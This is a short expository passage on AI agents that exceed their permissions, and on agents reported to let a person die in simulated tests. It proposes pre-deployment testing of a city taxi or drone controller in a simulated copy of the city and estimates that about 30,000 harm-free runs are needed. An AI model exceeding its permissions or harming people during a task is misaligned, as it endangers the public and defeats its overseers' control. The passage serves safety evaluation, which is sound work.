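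It is well established that agents sometimes exceed their permissions to complete a task. Researchers have seen agents let a person die only in simulation, and mostly with older models or those from certain companies. There is no evidence yet that an agent would use a machine to injure someone on its own initiative. The first city to connect such a model to its taxis would have to test it beforehand or learn from accidents whether it would injure people.

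Such a test could use a simulated copy of the city with the same cameras, commands and limits as the real one. The testers would add conflicts unlike the published ones, such as a dispatcher who keeps recalling drones just before they reach their target. Every conflict would leave the controller a harmless way to proceed. The testers would need about 30,000 independent runs without serious harm to be 95% confident that the controller causes it in fewer than one conflict in 10,000. If each run took a minute and 20 ran at once, that would take about 25 hours.
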